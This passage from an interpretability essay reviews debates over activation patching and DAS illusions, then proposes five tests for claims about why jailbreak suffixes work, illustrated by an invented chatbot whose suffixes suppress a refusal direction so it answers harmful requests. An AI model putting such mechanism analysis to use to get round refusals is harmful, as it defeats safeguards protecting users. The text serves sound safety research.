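*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that an intervention meant to test whether a model uses a variable can produce exactly the expected answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

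Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output. It stores *x* as three numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The third number carries the signal from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and the second is connected to the output but dormant, because it is always 0.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and copy in part of its activation from a run on 5. The two activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). If we copy only the third number, the output becomes 5, the same as in the run on 5. If we instead copy along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, which combines the disconnected number with the dormant one, we add 2 to both and get (3, 2, 1). The output is again 5, since 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although the third number hasn't changed. The first number differs between the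 two inputs, and patching along this direction turns part of that difference into a change in the dormant second number.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. The model is given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to somebody, and it should predict "Mary" as the recipient. They used DAS to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names. Copying the layer's activation along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Copying the layer's whole activation increased the preference by 8%.

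They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. That direction could not depend on anything the layer had learned, so working directions can evidently be as easy to find as working strings.

### Was it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, disputed this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think the results show how networks distribute information across many neurons, and they argue that the test for an illusion can reject a correct explanation.

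Their example is the third number in the copying network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along the whole direction changes the output from 1 to 5, while copying along the connected part alone changes it only to 1.8. Makelov and colleagues' test would therefore make the correct direction look like an illusion.

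The drop occurs because the connected part has a length of only about 0.45, which weakens the copying. If we scale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, the output becomes 5 again and the correct direction passes. Wu and colleagues state that scaling would make the drop larger, but in this calculation it removes the drop. Their broader point still holds, because the illusory direction also passes the scaled test. Because this network has only one output, it has only one connected direction, and the test can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the layer has hundreds of connected directions.

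Wu and colleagues also object that the direction in GPT-2 small changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so halving the model's preference is a large effect for one component. Both points are reasonable, which is why it helps to report changes in probability as well as changes in the answer.

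Another objection is to the experiments where Makelov and colleagues changed a model's answers to factual questions, for example from Paris to Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, it may work only for that pair. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentences.

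Makelov and colleagues concede that it is hard to define the true explanation of a network. The intervention might separate two meaningful signals in the MLP layer that normally cancel out. They consider this unlikely, partly because they could find such directions in layers with random weights.

For claims about jailbreak suffixes, we can avoid much of this dispute by asking what the model does without intervention. Copying the layer's whole activation hardly affected the answer, so the layer as a whole was not carrying the information about name order, whether or not it contained signals that cancelled out. But this comparison alone can't identify a correct direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a direction Makelov and colleagues considered faithful also had a larger effect than copying the whole activation, at 140.7% compared with 123.6%.

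### How often do interventions succeed for the wrong reason?

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in ways that activate hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026) tried to distinguish the two cases in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted pathways in four language models. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt, as the number *u* in the invented chatbot is on ordinary text. They could then switch the pathways off to see which interventions had relied on them.

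DAS trained on models with planted pathways readily found those pathways. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", the planted pathways supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of successful interventions for the three most visible kinds of pathway. Checking whether the edited activations looked natural did not help identify these cases. On this task, interventions that succeeded for the wrong reason produced activations that were, if anything, closer to natural ones than the other interventions did.

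In models without planted pathways, the problem was usually rare. At most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. But in a test of subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did when the researchers barred DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. That restriction was meant to make interventions succeed through the wrong mechanism, so 30% isn't an estimate for ordinary research. The figures for GPT-2 and Pythia could be too low, because the detection method often misses pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

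To detect these cases, Liu and Chen force later neurons to stay within the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the effect disappears. Researchers could apply the same check to suffixes, taking the ranges from ordinary requests that the model answers. In the invented chatbot, this would show that the odd token's effect depends on *u*.

### Changing one thing at a time can miss the mechanism

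Suppose a chatbot refuses only when two internal signals are both high, and a suffix lowers both. Restoring either signal alone doesn't bring the refusal back, so both look irrelevant. If instead either signal is enough for a refusal, restoring one brings the refusal back, so each looks like the whole explanation. Vaidyanathan and Arbour (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found both kinds of error when studying how GPT-2 chooses between names. Some components looked unimportant and others looked more important than they were, because their effects depended on the state of other components.

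In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) explain why more experiments of the same kind may not help. Suppose component A feeds into component B. If we change A, B recomputes its value, and if we change B, A keeps its original value. We never see what happens when A has changed and B has a value other than the recomputed one, so two theories can predict the same result for every such experiment but different results for that case.

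Researchers can avoid this problem by changing both components together. Kadu and colleagues did this for two attention heads in the same GPT-2 task. Changing the first head altered the second head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, so changing one head at a time would have been a good guide in this case. They also set their criteria in advance and repeated the test on 24 new prompts, and the results met the criteria for all eight sentence templates. The errors that Vaidyanathan and Arbour found in the same task show that researchers can't assume every pair of components is this independent.

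### People find stories in gibberish

An imaginative reader can find many meanings in a string of twenty unrelated tokens. If a suffix contains "director", "script" and some brackets, we might decide that it makes the model treat the request as part of a film, but an explanation involving a company or a computer program would be equally plausible.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' random sentences give some idea of how easily people see patterns that nobody put there. Both annotators found a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets, and only one did in 11 more, so at least one person saw a pattern in just over half of the sets. The annotators didn't know which sets were random, whereas someone interpreting a jailbreak suffix usually knows what it does and expects it to have a meaning.

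Researchers can guard against this by showing several people the suffix along with decoys, such as failed suffixes from the same search, and checking whether their interpretations agree. They should also write down what an interpretation predicts before they test it. For example, if the film interpretation is right, plain instructions to treat the request as part of a film should have a similar effect.

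### Which tests should a claim pass?

These remedies can be combined into five tests:

| Test | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Find the variable in ordinary text, without using the attack | Mistaking a side effect of the attack for something the model normally uses |
| Compare with matched controls, such as random suffixes and random directions | Crediting a specific cause with the effect of any strange text or large disturbance |
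| Repeat the search from different starting points | Interpreting the arbitrary details of one string |
| Intervene in both directions, to restore refusal and to remove it | Mistaking a detectable difference for a cause |
| Predict new cases before running them | Fitting a story to results already known |

A claim has to pass all of the tests. For example, the claim that the odd token in the invented chatbot works through the normal refusal mechanism would fail only the first.

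To see how the tests work together, suppose researchers find a suffix full of brackets and fragments of code. With the suffix, another invented chatbot answers 60 of 100 harmful requests instead of 2. The researchers claim the suffix works because the chatbot mistakes the request for part of a computer program.

They compute a "code" direction from ordinary text by subtracting the average activation for prose from the average for programs, and scale it so that prose has an average reading of 0 and programs 10. The direction also works on programming languages they left out of the calculation. The suffix raises the average reading for harmful requests from 0 to 8, as the claim predicts.

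Next, they shuffle the suffix's tokens as a control. The shuffled versions raise the reading to 7, but the chatbot answers only 3 of the 100 requests. Looking like code is therefore not enough to make the chatbot answer, unless the difference between a reading of 7 and one of 8 is important.

Twenty more searches produce 12 working suffixes. Five contain code, and the other seven are mostly names and word fragments. Those seven have code readings below 2 but work about as well as the five with code, so looking like code isn't necessary either.

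The interventions also count against the claim. When the researchers reduce the code reading to 0 with the original suffix present, the chatbot still answers 57 requests, compared with 56 after equally large changes in random directions. Raising the reading to 8 on plain harmful requests makes it answer only 3. If the claim were true, placing a request inside a real program should also get the chatbot to answer, but it answers 4 of the 100 such prompts the researchers write.

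The code was real, and the chatbot represented it, but it didn't cause the jailbreak. The researchers therefore test whether the suffixes instead suppress the variable that controls ordinary refusals. They compute a refusal direction from ordinary requests and measure it in the middle layers, where it is less likely to reflect only the first word of the answer. All 12 new suffixes lower the reading. The original suffix lowers it from 6 to 2, while the shuffled versions lower it only to 5.5.

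They then set the reading for each request back to its value without the suffix. This reduces the number of harmful requests the chatbot answers from 60 to 9, while random changes of the same size reduce it only to 52. The same procedure doesn't make the chatbot refuse harmless requests, so the procedure isn't simply forcing a refusal. Lowering the reading to 2 without any suffix makes the chatbot answer 55 harmful requests.

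For the last test, the researchers collect 50 new suffixes, including many from failed searches, and predict that those with a reading below 3 will work on a new request. Of the 20 below 3, 18 work, compared with 4 of the 30 above it. The four that work despite a higher reading may act through another variable, which the researchers could look for by repeating the tests on those suffixes.

The revised claim is about a mechanism in one chatbot. It gives no reason to think the brackets mean anything, and the researchers would have to retrain the chatbot to find out whether the weakness returns.
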